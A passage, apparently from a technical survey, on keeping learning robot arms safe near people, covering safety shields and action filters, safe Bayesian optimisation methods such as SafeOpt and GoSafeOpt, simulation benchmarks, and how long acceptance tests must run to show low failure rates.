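In the second experiment, the person blocked the shortest path but never the goal. The shielded arm learned to go round the person, but the unshielded arm never learned to get past. The unshielded arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% of episodes later.

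The opposite effects probably come from the data each arm gathered. With random goals, many routes didn't pass near the person, so the unshielded arm could complete most of its episodes. The shielded arm lost time whenever the shield braked, including for approaches that would have been harmless. When the person blocked the path, however, nearly every early attempt without a shield ended in a collision at the same place. With the shield, the arm stopped instead and could use its remaining actions to try another direction.

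Other simulations fit this explanation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* found that its filter sped up learning, and attributed this to less unsafe exploration. The benefit was smaller in one of its two tasks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter also sped up the training of a drifting car, and the filter's corrections became smaller as the policy improved.

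Thumm and Althoff used only one recorded movement, and the recorded person couldn't react to the arm. A real person might step aside or move into the arm's new path, so the learned detour may not work as well in practice.

### Making the robot rely less on its shield

A policy can complete its task and still depend on the shield to brake at the last moment. The person stays safe, but abrupt stops are unpleasant and take time to recover from. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that frequent corrections can also take a robot far from its intended path.

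The simplest response is to subtract reward whenever the shield intervenes. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested this in Point-Button, a Safety Gym task in which a robot presses buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 did not change the number of interventions. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot put avoiding the shield above everything else and earned far less reward. A value in between might work, but finding it would take more training runs, possibly again for every new task.

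The 2023 study therefore checks each action before the robot begins it. The shield approves only one short step at a time, so it may allow the start of an action that it later has to interrupt. The additional check covers the whole action followed by a stop. If the action fails, the robot can use one of two methods:

- *Proactive replacement* tries random actions until one passes the check. If none does, the robot takes a neutral action, such as staying where it is.
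- *Proactive projection* moves the end of the planned motion to a nearby point that the robot can reach without triggering the shield.

The original shield remains active, so a mistake by either method can cause an unnecessary stop but not a dangerous motion.

In a simulated reaching task beside a person, a shielded arm triggered the failsafe manoeuvre in 2.5% of its actions, and in up to 7.5% early in training. Replacement and projection each reduced the rate to about 0.25%. In an episode of the maximum length, 400 actions, this means about one interruption instead of ten. Replacement did not lower the reward, and projection lowered it only slightly. Neither added much computing time on average, but replacement was occasionally slow when it couldn't find an acceptable action.

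In the Safety Gym tasks, projection again greatly reduced the number of interventions but slightly lowered the reward. Replacement was less effective because its random search often failed to find an action that passed the safety filter.

The study also tried to limit the number of interventions with the PID-Lagrangian method, which adjusts a penalty automatically. Even after extensive tuning, it did not produce a good policy for the arm. In Point-Button, the same method reduced the number of wrong buttons pressed. The shield could not prevent these errors, because a button can become the wrong one while a stationary robot is touching it.

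*CBF-RL* (2025) trains the policy to work without a filter. During training, it combines a closed-form filter with a reward for satisfying the barrier condition, and it reports fewer unsafe actions afterwards. Such a policy would still need the filter when working beside a person.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three ways of altering actions on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone that had to hover in place. They trained each of five learning algorithms ten times. All three methods prevented every violation, whereas policies without a filter still violated the limits after their performance had levelled off.

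On the drone, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. Random replacement makes the robot explore the whole safe set, whereas projection concentrates exploration on the boundary of that set. Near the boundary, few safe actions may be available in the next state, so several unsafe proposals in a row can leave the robot with almost none. Small numerical errors also made some projection problems impossible to solve, so the robot still needed a fallback.

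The masking method rescales the policy's output to fit a box of safe actions, which must have the same centre as the box of all actions. If speeds range from −1 to 1 m/s and the safe range is −0.5 to 0.5 m/s, an output of 0.8 m/s becomes 0.4 m/s. The shared centre suits a hovering drone better than an arm near a person. An arm may be allowed to retreat at 1 m/s but approach at only 0.5 m/s, and a centred box would then needlessly limit retreat to 0.5 m/s.

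Recording the proposed action with a penalty worked best for both projection and replacement. Recording the executed action helped projection but made replacement worse. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a replacement action usually differs more from the proposed action than a projected one does, so the policy is less likely to have chosen it.

Even a constant penalty improved training on the drone, though not in Point-Button. This is probably because the drone's task, hovering near the centre, is also its safest behaviour, so it loses nothing by avoiding the filter. A robot that hands over parts, however, has to approach the person. If the penalty is too large, the robot can learn to avoid the filter by giving up on the handover.

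Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement because it is simple and performed well. A failsafe manoeuvre with a penalty was among their best methods, though random safe actions may be better if they are easy to find. They suggest projection mainly where the engineer already has a suitable barrier function or predictive controller. They tested the methods on only two small stabilisation tasks, so the ranking could differ for a robot arm working with a person.

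### SAGE: soft corrections for learning, exact ones for the robot

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured the drawbacks of a filter in a task closer to human-robot collaboration. In nine simulated scenarios, three carriers moved a shared load through gates, corridors and a maze. Each carrier's policy was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can inspect. A quadratic program then corrected the three carriers' actions together to satisfy the barrier conditions.

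*SAGE* keeps the exact quadratic program for every action that the robots execute, but adds a softer correction to the learning calculation. The softer version minimises

½‖ã − a‖² + (κ/2)(excess)²

where a is the policy's action, ã is the softly corrected one, and the excess is the amount by which ã still violates the constraint, after scaling g to length 1. With one active constraint, the derivative along g is 1/(1 + κ) instead of zero.

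With κ = 4, the policy keeps a fifth of its signal in that direction. In the earlier example, the soft correction changes (0.8, 0.2) to (0.544, 0.072), which removes four fifths of the excess. The corrected action still violates the constraint, so the robot can't rely on the soft correction for safety. During training, the algorithm draws a random proposal around the softly corrected action, and the exact quadratic program corrects that proposal before execution. Training gradually increases κ, which makes the soft correction stricter.

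| Training method | Successful runs | Collision steps per 1,000 | Dropped loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| Exact filter only | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
| Exact filter and soft correction | 67.7% | 1.4 | 25.6% |
| Full *SAGE* method | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% |

The filter alone prevented 98.5% of collision steps, but it lowered the success rate by eight percentage points and more than doubled the number of dropped loads. Adding the soft correction to training restored the success rate with the filter unchanged, so most of that decline was due to failed learning. The full method also coordinates the updates of the three policies, which accounts for the last improvement. The standard deviations are 4.3 points without a filter and 2.7 points for the full method, so the results are weak evidence that *SAGE* does better than having no filter.

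In the scenario with the narrowest gate, the success rate fell from 68.7% to 48.1% with the filter, and *SAGE* raised it only to 58.3%. The remaining loss could come from safety itself, conservatism or imperfect learning, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

The policies also learned actions that needed less correction. With the exact filter alone, 24.2% of the decision trees' actions violated at least one constraint, compared with 12.4% when training included the soft correction. The average correction during training fell by 85%. After training, without the soft correction, it fell less, from 0.21 to 0.13.

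*SAGE* doesn't provide a hard guarantee against collisions, because its barrier conditions rely on an approximate prediction of the next step. In trials with two humanoid robots and a person, the filter treated the person's measured movement as given and corrected only the robots. The group carried loads through confined passages, with a minimum clearance of about 9 cm. These trials show that the method can run on real robots, but they didn't compare it with other training methods.

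### Choosing a remedy

Before changing the training, an engineer can test in simulation whether the filter is the problem, for example by running a simple hand-written motion through it. If this motion does better than the learned policy, the filter permits better behaviour than the robot has learned. If the filter also blocks the hand-written motion, a slower and more accurate check can show whether the motion is unsafe.

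| Symptom | Likely cause | Suitable change |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks motions that a more accurate check approves | Conservatism | Improve the model behind the filter and keep the training method |
| The filter corrects almost every action, always in the same direction | No learning signal along g | Penalise the size of the correction, or train with a soft correction as in *SAGE* |
| Training fails to converge with projection inside the policy | The derivative of the projection | Treat the filter as part of the environment |
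| On-policy training gets worse when it uses executed actions | The data no longer match the policy | Record the proposed actions, with a penalty if it helps |
| The robot often brakes halfway through an action | The shield checks only one short step ahead | Use proactive replacement or projection |
| The robot avoids the task after the engineer adds a penalty | The penalty outweighs the reward | Reduce the penalty, or check whole actions in advance |

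A robot that stays safe but never finishes its task needs a different remedy. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a learned policy with a slower fallback controller that provably reaches the goal. A critic helps determine which of the two controls the robot at each step, and the combination still provably reaches the goal.

This wrapper does not detect unsafe actions, so a robot beside a person would still need its shield. The shield could interrupt the fallback controller as well, in which case the proof that the robot reaches its goal would no longer apply.

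## Tuning the robot with safe Bayesian optimisation

Filters, rewards and training algorithms have numerical settings that an engineer must choose, such as the penalty for triggering a shield. *Bayesian optimisation* searches for good settings in few trials. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting to try. Safe Bayesian optimisation tries only settings that are safe with high probability according to the model.

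### Where the tuning happens

The tuning layer sits above the policy and the controller. It chooses a few numbers, such as the arm's stiffness or its speed limit near a hand, and keeps them fixed for a whole trial. After the trial, it receives a score for performance and a measurement for each safety condition, such as the peak contact force. The calculation runs between trials, so it doesn't have to fit into the control cycle, but the person's time is limited. Fifty ten-second handovers take about eight minutes. A setting that affects learning, such as a penalty weight, takes longer to tune because each trial then includes a training run.

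The engineer also has to decide which settings the tuner may change. If it can raise a shield's energy threshold or lower the assumed speed of the hand, it can make the robot faster by weakening the safety condition. If those settings stay fixed, the shield still protects the person when the tuner chooses badly, and a bad choice usually makes the handover slow or jerky. Safe Bayesian optimisation is meant for the harder case, in which safety depends on the settings being tuned.

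### Gaussian processes

Suppose an engineer wants to tune the gripper's speed limit near the hand. Let g(a) be the safety margin at speed limit a, defined as 50 N minus the peak contact force. The robot has made one trial at 0.2 m/s, and the margin was 30 N.

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives a best estimate μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a) for every setting, including those the robot hasn't tried. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, and a function called the *kernel* specifies how similar. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, used the kernel

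k(a, a′) = κ²(1 + √3 r)e^(−√3 r), where r = |a − a′|/ℓ

Here κ is the typical size of the margin, and the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the similarity fades with distance. After some trials with results y, the estimates are

μ(a) = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ²(a) = κ² − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

The matrix K contains the kernel values for every pair of past trials, the vector k contains the kernel values between a and each past trial, and s is the standard deviation of the noise. With κ = 20 N, ℓ = 0.5 m/s and s = 2 N, the single trial at 0.2 m/s gives an estimate of 28.3 ± 6.4 N for 0.3 m/s. Far from any trial, the estimate returns to 0 ± 20 N.

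The engineer has to choose κ and ℓ before the search begins. Berkenkamp and colleagues keep them fixed during the search, because it selects its own data and refitting them to that data can make the model overconfident.

### One round of SafeOpt

Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced *SafeOpt* in 2015 for problems in which one function measures both performance and safety. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to separate safety constraints. Their practical version marks a setting as safe if the lower bound μ − 2σ is at least zero. The table applies this rule to the example.

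| Speed limit | Estimated margin after one trial | Lower bound after one trial | Lower bound after two trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 29.7 ± 2.0 N | 25.7 N | 25.8 N |
| 0.3 m/s | 28.3 ± 6.4 N | 15.5 N | 22.6 N |
| 0.4 m/s | 25.1 ± 10.8 N | 3.6 N | 22.0 N |
| 0.5 m/s | 21.4 ± 13.9 N | −6.4 N | 10.9 N |
| 0.6 m/s | 17.7 ± 16.1 N | −14.5 N | −1.2 N |

After the first trial, the settings up to 0.4 m/s are safe. The robot is not allowed to try 0.5 m/s yet, even though the best estimate of the force there is 21.4 N, well below the limit.

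SafeOpt then looks for two kinds of safe setting to try. *Maximisers* are settings that might perform best. Suppose a second Gaussian process predicts 5.8 to 6.2 handovers a minute at 0.2 m/s, 5 to 8 at 0.3 and 4.5 to 9.5 at 0.4. The best guaranteed rate is 5.8, and all three settings might beat it, so all three are maximisers. *Expanders* are settings where a good result would let SafeOpt classify more settings as safe. Here 0.4 m/s is an expander, because a large safety margin there would raise the lower bound on the margin at 0.5 m/s above zero.

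SafeOpt picks the setting with the widest range of uncertainty from both groups, here 0.4 m/s. Suppose this trial has a margin of 26 N. The lower bound at 0.5 m/s rises to 10.9 N, so that setting now counts as safe, while 0.6 m/s narrowly fails to qualify. Each round repeats these steps with one more result. The search ends when the safe set stops growing and the remaining uncertainty is small.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used the method to tune two gains of a flying quadrotor. Their safety condition was that no setting should perform significantly worse than the starting one, and the method met it in all 30 flights. Computing each suggested setting took well under a second on a laptop. With a different controller, a search that ignored the safety constraints eventually tried an unsafe setting.

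Their model can also include a *context*, a condition that the robot can't choose. Their context was the quadrotor's flying speed, and in a handover it could be the weight of the part. Trials with a light part provide information about a slightly heavier one. The guarantee holds only if the robot has at least one known safe setting for every context it encounters. Otherwise, it has to stop and ask an expert.

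### What the guarantee covers

The theorem for SafeOpt states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the search ends close to the best setting that it can safely reach. It assumes a safe starting setting, well-behaved noise, and a known limit B on how large and how irregular the unknown function is. (The original version also needs a limit on how steep the function is.) The lower bound must then be μ − mσ, with the multiplier

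m = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where γ measures how much the trials so far could have revealed about the function. The multiplier is therefore always larger than B. In the example, a multiplier of 2 allows speeds up to 0.4 m/s after the first trial. A multiplier of 4 allows only 0.3 m/s, and with a multiplier of 5 the robot can't leave its starting setting.

Even a valid bound applies only to g(a), the margin without noise. This is the margin the engineer wants if the noise comes from the force sensor, but the model also treats differences in how hard people grip as noise. If the margin is normally distributed across handovers, with a mean of 5 N and a standard deviation of 10 N, about 31% of handovers exceed the force limit even though the setting counts as safe. Reducing this to 1% would require an average margin of about 23 N.

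Tuning tends to push the robot towards its safety limit. In a simulated tuning task for a Franka arm, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) found the highest rewards where the safety margin was small. If a robot performs better when it moves faster near a hand, tuning will push it towards the limit in the same way.

### A bound that users rarely know

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that SafeOpt has no safety guarantee as it is used in practice. To their knowledge, all earlier implementations replaced the theoretical multiplier with a constant, usually 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues had described this as roughly limiting the probability of failure in each trial instead of over the whole search. In the worst case, where every trial is exactly at the edge of the safe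 set, a 2.3% risk per trial would give about a 50% chance of at least one failure in 30 independent trials.

Using the correct multiplier isn't enough to ensure safety, because the multiplier depends on B. B is an upper bound on the function's *norm* in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that the kernel can describe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer study behind the 2025 paper, found no practically relevant example of anyone turning realistic engineering knowledge into a number for B. In numerical experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, setting B too low led to significant safety violations.

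Their alternative, *LoSBO*, takes its safety rule from a *Lipschitz constant* L, which is a limit on how steeply the margin can change. If a trial at a measured margin y and the noise is never larger than E, then

g(a′) ≥ y − E − L|a − a′|

The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe setting to try next, so a wrong multiplier makes the search slower but not more dangerous.

L has a physical meaning, so an engineer can estimate it. In the spring model of a collision, the force on a free hand rises by √(μk), or about 199 N, for each additional m/s, where μ is now the combined mass of the arm and the hand. With y = 30 N and E = 5 N, the first trial shows that speeds up to 0.32 m/s are safe. For a trapped hand, L is 565 N per m/s and the limit is 0.24 m/s, so the robot couldn't try 0.3 m/s. The estimate of L may still be wrong, because Kirschner and colleagues found that such models can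 underestimate the force on a trapped hand. The limit on noise is also a problem when a person is involved, since someone may suddenly push against the gripper.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), however, argues that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead deliberately overestimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting search is safe. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm from data, and notes that a bound that is too high makes the search overly cautious, while one that is too low may lead to unsafe trials. For contact force, the Lipschitz constant has the advantage that an engineer can compare it with measurements in newtons, but this advantage largely disappears for an abstract performance score.

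Fiedler and colleagues tested LoSBO on synthetic functions, where it did well against other versions of SafeOpt. Their experiments didn't include a robot.

### The cost of each suggestion

The time needed to fit a Gaussian process exactly grows with the cube of the number of trials, so doubling the trials makes the fit take eight times as long. This matters little for 30 trials but becomes a problem after several hundred.

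The computation grows even faster with the number of settings. SafeOpt checks a fixed grid of combinations. With 10 values per setting, the grid has 1,000 points for three settings and 100 million for eight. After 50 trials, computing the lower bound at one point takes about 2,500 multiplications. At a billion multiplications a second, the small grid takes 2.5 milliseconds and the large one over four minutes, much longer than a handover. Fiedler and colleagues also propose a version of LoSBO that avoids the grid by improving randomly chosen starting points step by step.

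In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation the model needs with *CoLSafe*, a method that replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the results from nearby trials. In the simplest version, the estimate for 0.3 m/s is the plain average of the results from all trials within a chosen distance λ, such as 0.1 m/s. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of trials, or more slowly with an efficient implementation.

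The average is less accurate because it mixes results from different settings. Its guaranteed error bound is at least Lλ, however many trials the robot makes. With L = 199 N per m/s and λ = 0.1 m/s, that is about 20 N, or two thirds of the 30 N margin in the example. A smaller λ lowers this minimum but leaves fewer trials to average. CoLSafe also needs a known Lipschitz constant and still uses a grid.

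Baumann and colleagues compared SafeOpt and CoLSafe on a simulated Franka arm with two parameters to tune. After 410 trials, SafeOpt needed about an hour on a laptop to suggest the next combination to try, while CoLSafe needed 12.3 seconds. CoLSafe's safe set had stopped growing by trial 60. SafeOpt's kept growing and ended up larger, so it had a better chance of containing the best combination.

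They then tuned three stiffness gains on a real seven-joint Franka arm that had to follow a path without hitting an obstacle. The search started from the manufacturer's controller. CoLSafe caused no failures and improved the reward faster than SafeOpt.

Neither method could tune a neural network directly. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) notes that methods that keep an explicit safe set work only for policies with few parameters, such as simple industrial controllers. Even the small network in *ContactRL* has tens of thousands of adjustable weights. ActSafe instead learns a model of how the robot moves and estimates the model's uncertainty. It accepts a policy only if the expected cost stays within the limit under every model that fits the data. This works for larger policies, but the limit applies to the average cost, and the proof covers an idealised version of the algorithm.

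### Crossing a gap between safe regions

SafeOpt extends its safe set outwards from the starting setting, so it can't reach a safe region on the other side of an unsafe one. Suppose the setting is the gripper's sideways position as it passes a person's forearm. A search that starts on the left will find the best path on the left and stop, even if the parts tray is on the right. More trials wouldn't help, because the settings in between would send the gripper into the arm. These gaps also occur with less obvious settings, such as controller gains.

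Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, cross the gap by interrupting trials that go wrong. SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event with a result at the end, but a robot can observe its own motion and change its settings halfway through. GoSafe has three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the normal starting position.
2. It starts trials from other positions and speeds, to learn from which states a known setting can still keep the robot safe.
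3. It tries settings outside the safe set. If the robot is about to leave the states for which it knows a safe setting, it switches to that setting as a backup.

If a trial finishes without using the backup, its setting is safe and becomes the starting point for a new local search. The method finds the best setting overall only if the robot's motion under that setting stays within the states that have a backup.

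The researchers tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep balanced. GoSafe found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell, but the second stage alone took 100 trials. In two runs, a standard method that discourages unsafe settings without forbidding them found a similar controller in 28 and 18 trials, but the pole fell 10 and 7 times.

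That second stage makes GoSafe impractical for a robot arm, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removes this stage. During a safe trial, the robot passes through many states, and the setting used in that trial is therefore also safe from each of them. GoSafeOpt stores these states, so it obtains its backups without extra trials.

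During a risky trial, the robot compares its current state with the stored ones. Suppose a stored setting guarantees a clearance of at least 0.10 m, the clearance changes by at most 1 m per metre of movement, and the gripper moves at most 0.02 m between measurements. The trial may then continue as long as the gripper is within 0.08 m of the stored state. If the gripper moves farther away and no other stored state is close enough, the backup takes over. This rule works for conditions that must hold at every moment, such as a minimum distance, but not for limits on a total accumulated over the trial, because two halves of a trial may each stay within the limit but exceed it together.

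In 20 simulated runs with a Franka arm, SafeOpt found nothing better than its starting setting in 200 trials. GoSafeOpt found several separate safe regions and a considerably better setting. On average, 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The failures occurred during ordinary local search in one of the new regions, where Sukhija and colleagues suspect that the safety function is not smooth. SafeOpt might therefore have failed there too.

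An experiment on a real Franka arm tuned three stiffness gains for a path around a wall. In three runs of 50 trials each, the arm never hit the wall, and the final settings were considerably better than those from a scalable version of SafeOpt. Even if the trials were independent, 150 trials without a collision would rule out only collision rates above about 2%, at 95% confidence.

The backups depend on the wall not moving. The proof assumes that the same state and setting always lead to the same motion. A person's hand can start from the same place twice and move differently each time, so a setting that was safe last time may not be safe now. A shield's failsafe manoeuvre doesn't depend on the person repeating a movement.

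### Learning the limit itself

Sometimes the engineer knows what kind of limit the robot needs but not the number. For instance, people may dislike a robot moving too fast near their face but be unable to give a speed. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) uses two nested searches. The outer search looks for the missing numbers with ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The inner search trains a policy under the resulting constraint, using a Lagrangian multiplier.

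The engineer provides a template, such as "the speed never exceeds v", and a few recorded runs that an expert has labelled safe or unsafe. The outer search looks for the v with the lowest error, which is the average of the share of safe runs that the rule rejects and the share of unsafe runs that it accepts. If a limit rejects 1 of 10 safe runs and accepts 2 of 10 unsafe ones, its error is (10% + 20%)/2 = 15%. The robot then trains under the best limit, the expert labels 50 runs of the new policy, and the process repeats until enough of the runs are safe.

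Yifru and Baheri tested the method on three simulated tasks, starting each with 10 safe and 10 unsafe runs. The table gives the average number of constraint violations per episode at the end of training.

| Task | Unknown numbers | Rounds | No constraint | Learned constraint | True constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling between two boundaries | 2 | 9 | 390.3 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Reaching goals among eight hazards | 16 | 17 | 48.8 | 24.3 | 4.9 |
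| Running below a speed limit | 1 | 6 | 957.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The method worked well with one or two unknown numbers. With 16, it only halved the violations. The policy still had five times as many violations as a policy trained with the true constraint. In the first task, one learned boundary was 0.27 units too strict and the other was 0.064 units too loose. The learned speed limit was about 4% too high.

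The first task required 450 labels after the initial 20, the second 850 and the third 300. A program with access to the true constraint supplied the labels in place of an expert. A person who needed 30 seconds per run would spend about seven hours on the 850 labels and might judge the runs inconsistently. Training for 17 rounds of 1.5 million steps each takes 25.5 million steps, or about 30 days for a robot that takes ten steps a second.

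Yifru and Baheri acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee a safe policy. It also needs examples of unsafe behaviour, so it can't be used to find injury limits with real people. It could be useful for finding comfort limits, where an unsafe label means only that someone disliked the motion, while fixed limits on force and distance stay in place.

### Tuning with a person present

None of these safe-tuning experiments put a person within the robot's reach. The real robots were a quadrotor, a pendulum and Franka arms near fixed obstacles. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists other Bayesian optimisation research that does involve people, including work on tuning a collaborative controller to its user and on adjusting a back-support exoskeleton with a person in the loop.

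A person's reactions would also change during the search. Someone who flinches at the first handover may be relaxed by the twentieth and tired by the two-hundredth. SafeOpt assumes that g(a) stays the same, so it gives a margin measured in the first few minutes as much weight as one measured an hour later. An engineer could include the time or the number of handovers as a context, but the robot would then need a known safe setting for each stage of the session and more trials to learn how the stages differ.

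## Testing whether the result is safe, fast enough and useful

After the policy is trained and its settings are tuned, someone has to decide whether the robot may start work beside people. A proof of safety holds only if its assumptions are true, and a test covers only what happened while it ran. An acceptance procedure therefore starts by checking the proof's assumptions and allows people within the robot's reach only at the end.

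### An acceptance procedure

The engineer first checks every assumption by taking measurements on the real robot cell, with nobody nearby. For a reachability shield, these cover the arm's stopping time and tracking error, the error and delay of the sensors, and the map of surfaces that could trap a person. The engineer should measure under the worst conditions the job allows, such as the heaviest part and the highest speed. Suppose the shield is designed for a stopping time of 0.20 s, but the arm takes 0.26 s to stop with a 5 kg part. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers another 9.6 cm in the extra time, so the shield's capsules are too small and the proof doesn't apply to this cell. Any value outside its assumed range counts as a failure, even if the robot hasn't touched anything.

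ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, helps to make such checks precise. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, designers must now define each safety function in writing, including the event that triggers it, the required reaction and the time allowed for reaching a safe state. Engineers can test "the arm stands still within 0.20 s of a hand crossing the limit" by timing the stop, whereas "the robot stops safely" is too vague to test.

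The next measurement is the longest computing time. A shield that runs 250 times a second makes 900,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 takes too long, the shield misses its deadline nine times an hour, but the average computing time hardly changes. The engineer should measure on the computer that will control the robot, with the cameras and data logging running and as many people in view as the cell allows. The slowest check recorded may not be the slowest possible, so the engineer should also delay a check on purpose. The shield fails the test if the arm repeats its last command instead of carrying out the stored failsafe manoeuvre, or if missed deadlines are so common that the arm keeps stopping.

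The engineer then counts how often the filter intervenes, using a dummy or a simulated person. If the policy acts five times a second, intervening in 2.5% of actions means 450 interventions an hour, and 0.25% means 45. A high count suggests that the policy relies on the filter to slow the robot. If the filter corrects every action while the arm hovers in one place, the robot is deadlocked. A count of zero may mean that the filter is disconnected. The engineer should send some plainly unsafe commands, such as full speed towards the dummy, and confirm that the filter stops all of them.

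To measure how the filter affects performance, the engineer compares task times and success rates with and without it in simulation. Both versions should be tested with the same human movements and starting positions. The engineer should also count dangerous contacts, since the unfiltered robot may be faster because it allows them. In such a comparison, SARA shield kept about 93% of an unshielded arm's efficiency. The result is a failure if a simple hand-written motion does better under the same filter, which suggests a learning problem, or if the person would finish sooner without the robot.

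Finally, people whose movements were not used in training or tuning work with the real robot, with the filter on. The test fails if the success rate is lower or the number of interventions is higher than with the people whose movements were used. The number of participants matters more than the number of trials, because one person's handovers resemble each other. If 12 people all complete the test without a problem, up to 22% of people could still have one, at 95% confidence. With 60 people, the limit falls to about 5%.

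### Human-Robot Gym

The comparison in simulation needs simulated people who move like real ones. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) provides eight tasks in which a simulated person repeats movements recorded for that task with motion capture. It includes an earlier version of SARA shield. Thumm and colleagues trained a Schunk arm on six of the tasks with soft actor-critic, alone and with three kinds of expert guidance, using five random seeds for each method.

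| Task | Recorded motions | Shield mode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 12 | SSM | Solved |
| Pick and place | 12 | SSM | Solved |
| Lift an object together | 9 | SSM | Room for improvement |
| Hand an object to the person | 15 | PFL | Room for improvement |
| Take an object from the person | 11 | PFL | Not solved |
| Stack objects together | 8 | SSM | Not solved |
| Hold an object for inspection | 8 | SSM | Not evaluated |
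| Hammer together | 11 | SSM | Not evaluated |

Thumm and colleagues infer that complex manipulation or complex human movement makes a task difficult. The shield may also make handovers harder. Its contact mode slows the arm to 5 mm/s before any contact, so the last 2 cm can take four seconds. The later version of SARA shield lets a blunt gripper touch a hand at roughly a hundred times that speed. Thumm and colleagues trained every agent with the shield on, so the scores don't separate the shield's effect from the difficulty of the task.

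The expert for each task is a hand-written controller. The simplest form of guidance starts each training episode at a random point along one of the expert's runs, so the robot trains on the later stages of a task before it can reach them unaided. The other two forms also give the robot a bonus for resembling the expert, either in the states it reaches or in the actions it chooses.

Guidance helped when the reward came only at the end of a task. In pick and place, the bonus for actions similar to the expert's brought the success rate to nearly 100%, and the robot outperformed the expert. The bonus for similar states did not significantly improve results over the choice of starting points alone. In reaching and lifting, where the ordinary reward already measures progress at every step, guidance made no difference. The action bonus requires an expert that can suggest an action in any state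 during training, and for many manipulation tasks no such expert exists.

To test for overfitting, the researchers trained robots on seven of the nine lifting recordings and tested them on the other two. They did this for five splits, with five seeds each. Reward and success were only slightly lower on the unseen recordings, and the drop in reward was within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but all nine recordings were made for the same task. The researchers also split the data by recording, not by person, so the test doesn't replace a trial with new people.

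Replayed recordings have a more basic limitation, which is that the person can't react to the robot. During a handover, the recording has to wait until the robot has done its part. *Human-Robot Gym* fills the wait by running the recording slightly forwards and backwards around the pause:

t_A = t_I + Σ vᵢ sin((t − t_I)ωᵢ)

Here t_A is the point in the recording that the simulation shows, t is the current time, and t_I is when the pause begins. The amplitudes vᵢ and frequencies ωᵢ change randomly between episodes. With a single wave of amplitude 0.3 s and frequency 2 radians per second, the hand sways at up to 0.6 times its recorded speed.

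The simulated person waits as long as necessary and never flinches at a fast approach, so a policy may learn to depend on this behaviour. A real person kept waiting might lean in, pull back or reach for the part. A shield's guarantee covers any reaction within its assumed speed limit, but the measured success rate and number of interventions may not carry over to people who respond. However, an agent trained in the benchmark has already worked in real collaboration, in the 2023 study on reducing interventions.

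### How long a test would have to last

Suppose a robot has a probability p of a dangerous failure in any hour, independently of other hours. The probability of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The same rule works for trials instead of hours. To show that a robot exceeds a force limit in fewer than 0.2% of handovers, the rate *ContactRL* reported in simulation, an engineer needs about 1,500 handovers without a violation. At ten seconds each, that takes a little over four hours.

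For rare injuries, testing takes impractically long. Showing that the failure rate is below one per million hours takes about three million hours without a failure, which is about 340 years of continuous operation, or 1,500 years for a robot that works 2,000 hours a year. A single failure during the test raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test would have to run more than 50% longer to show the same rate.

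A fleet of 1,000 identical robots could collect three million hours in 125 days. But the hours count towards the same total only if all the robots run the same software in similar conditions, and if the policy changed every day, the count would restart every day. Simulation runs faster than real time, but it produces only the failures that its designers modelled. For example, a simulation with perfect cameras won't show a camera losing track of a hand in low sunlight.

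### Performance levels and the separate safety function

The same arithmetic applies to conventional safety devices, so their manufacturers calculate failure rates. ISO 13849-1 has five *performance levels*, from a (lowest) to e (highest), each covering a range of average dangerous failures per hour. Certifico and Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* list these ranges. A dangerous failure means that the safety function would not work when someone needed it, but does not by itself mean that anyone is injured. The last two columns apply the 3/n rule to the upper end of each range.

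| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free test hours | Years of one robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 |
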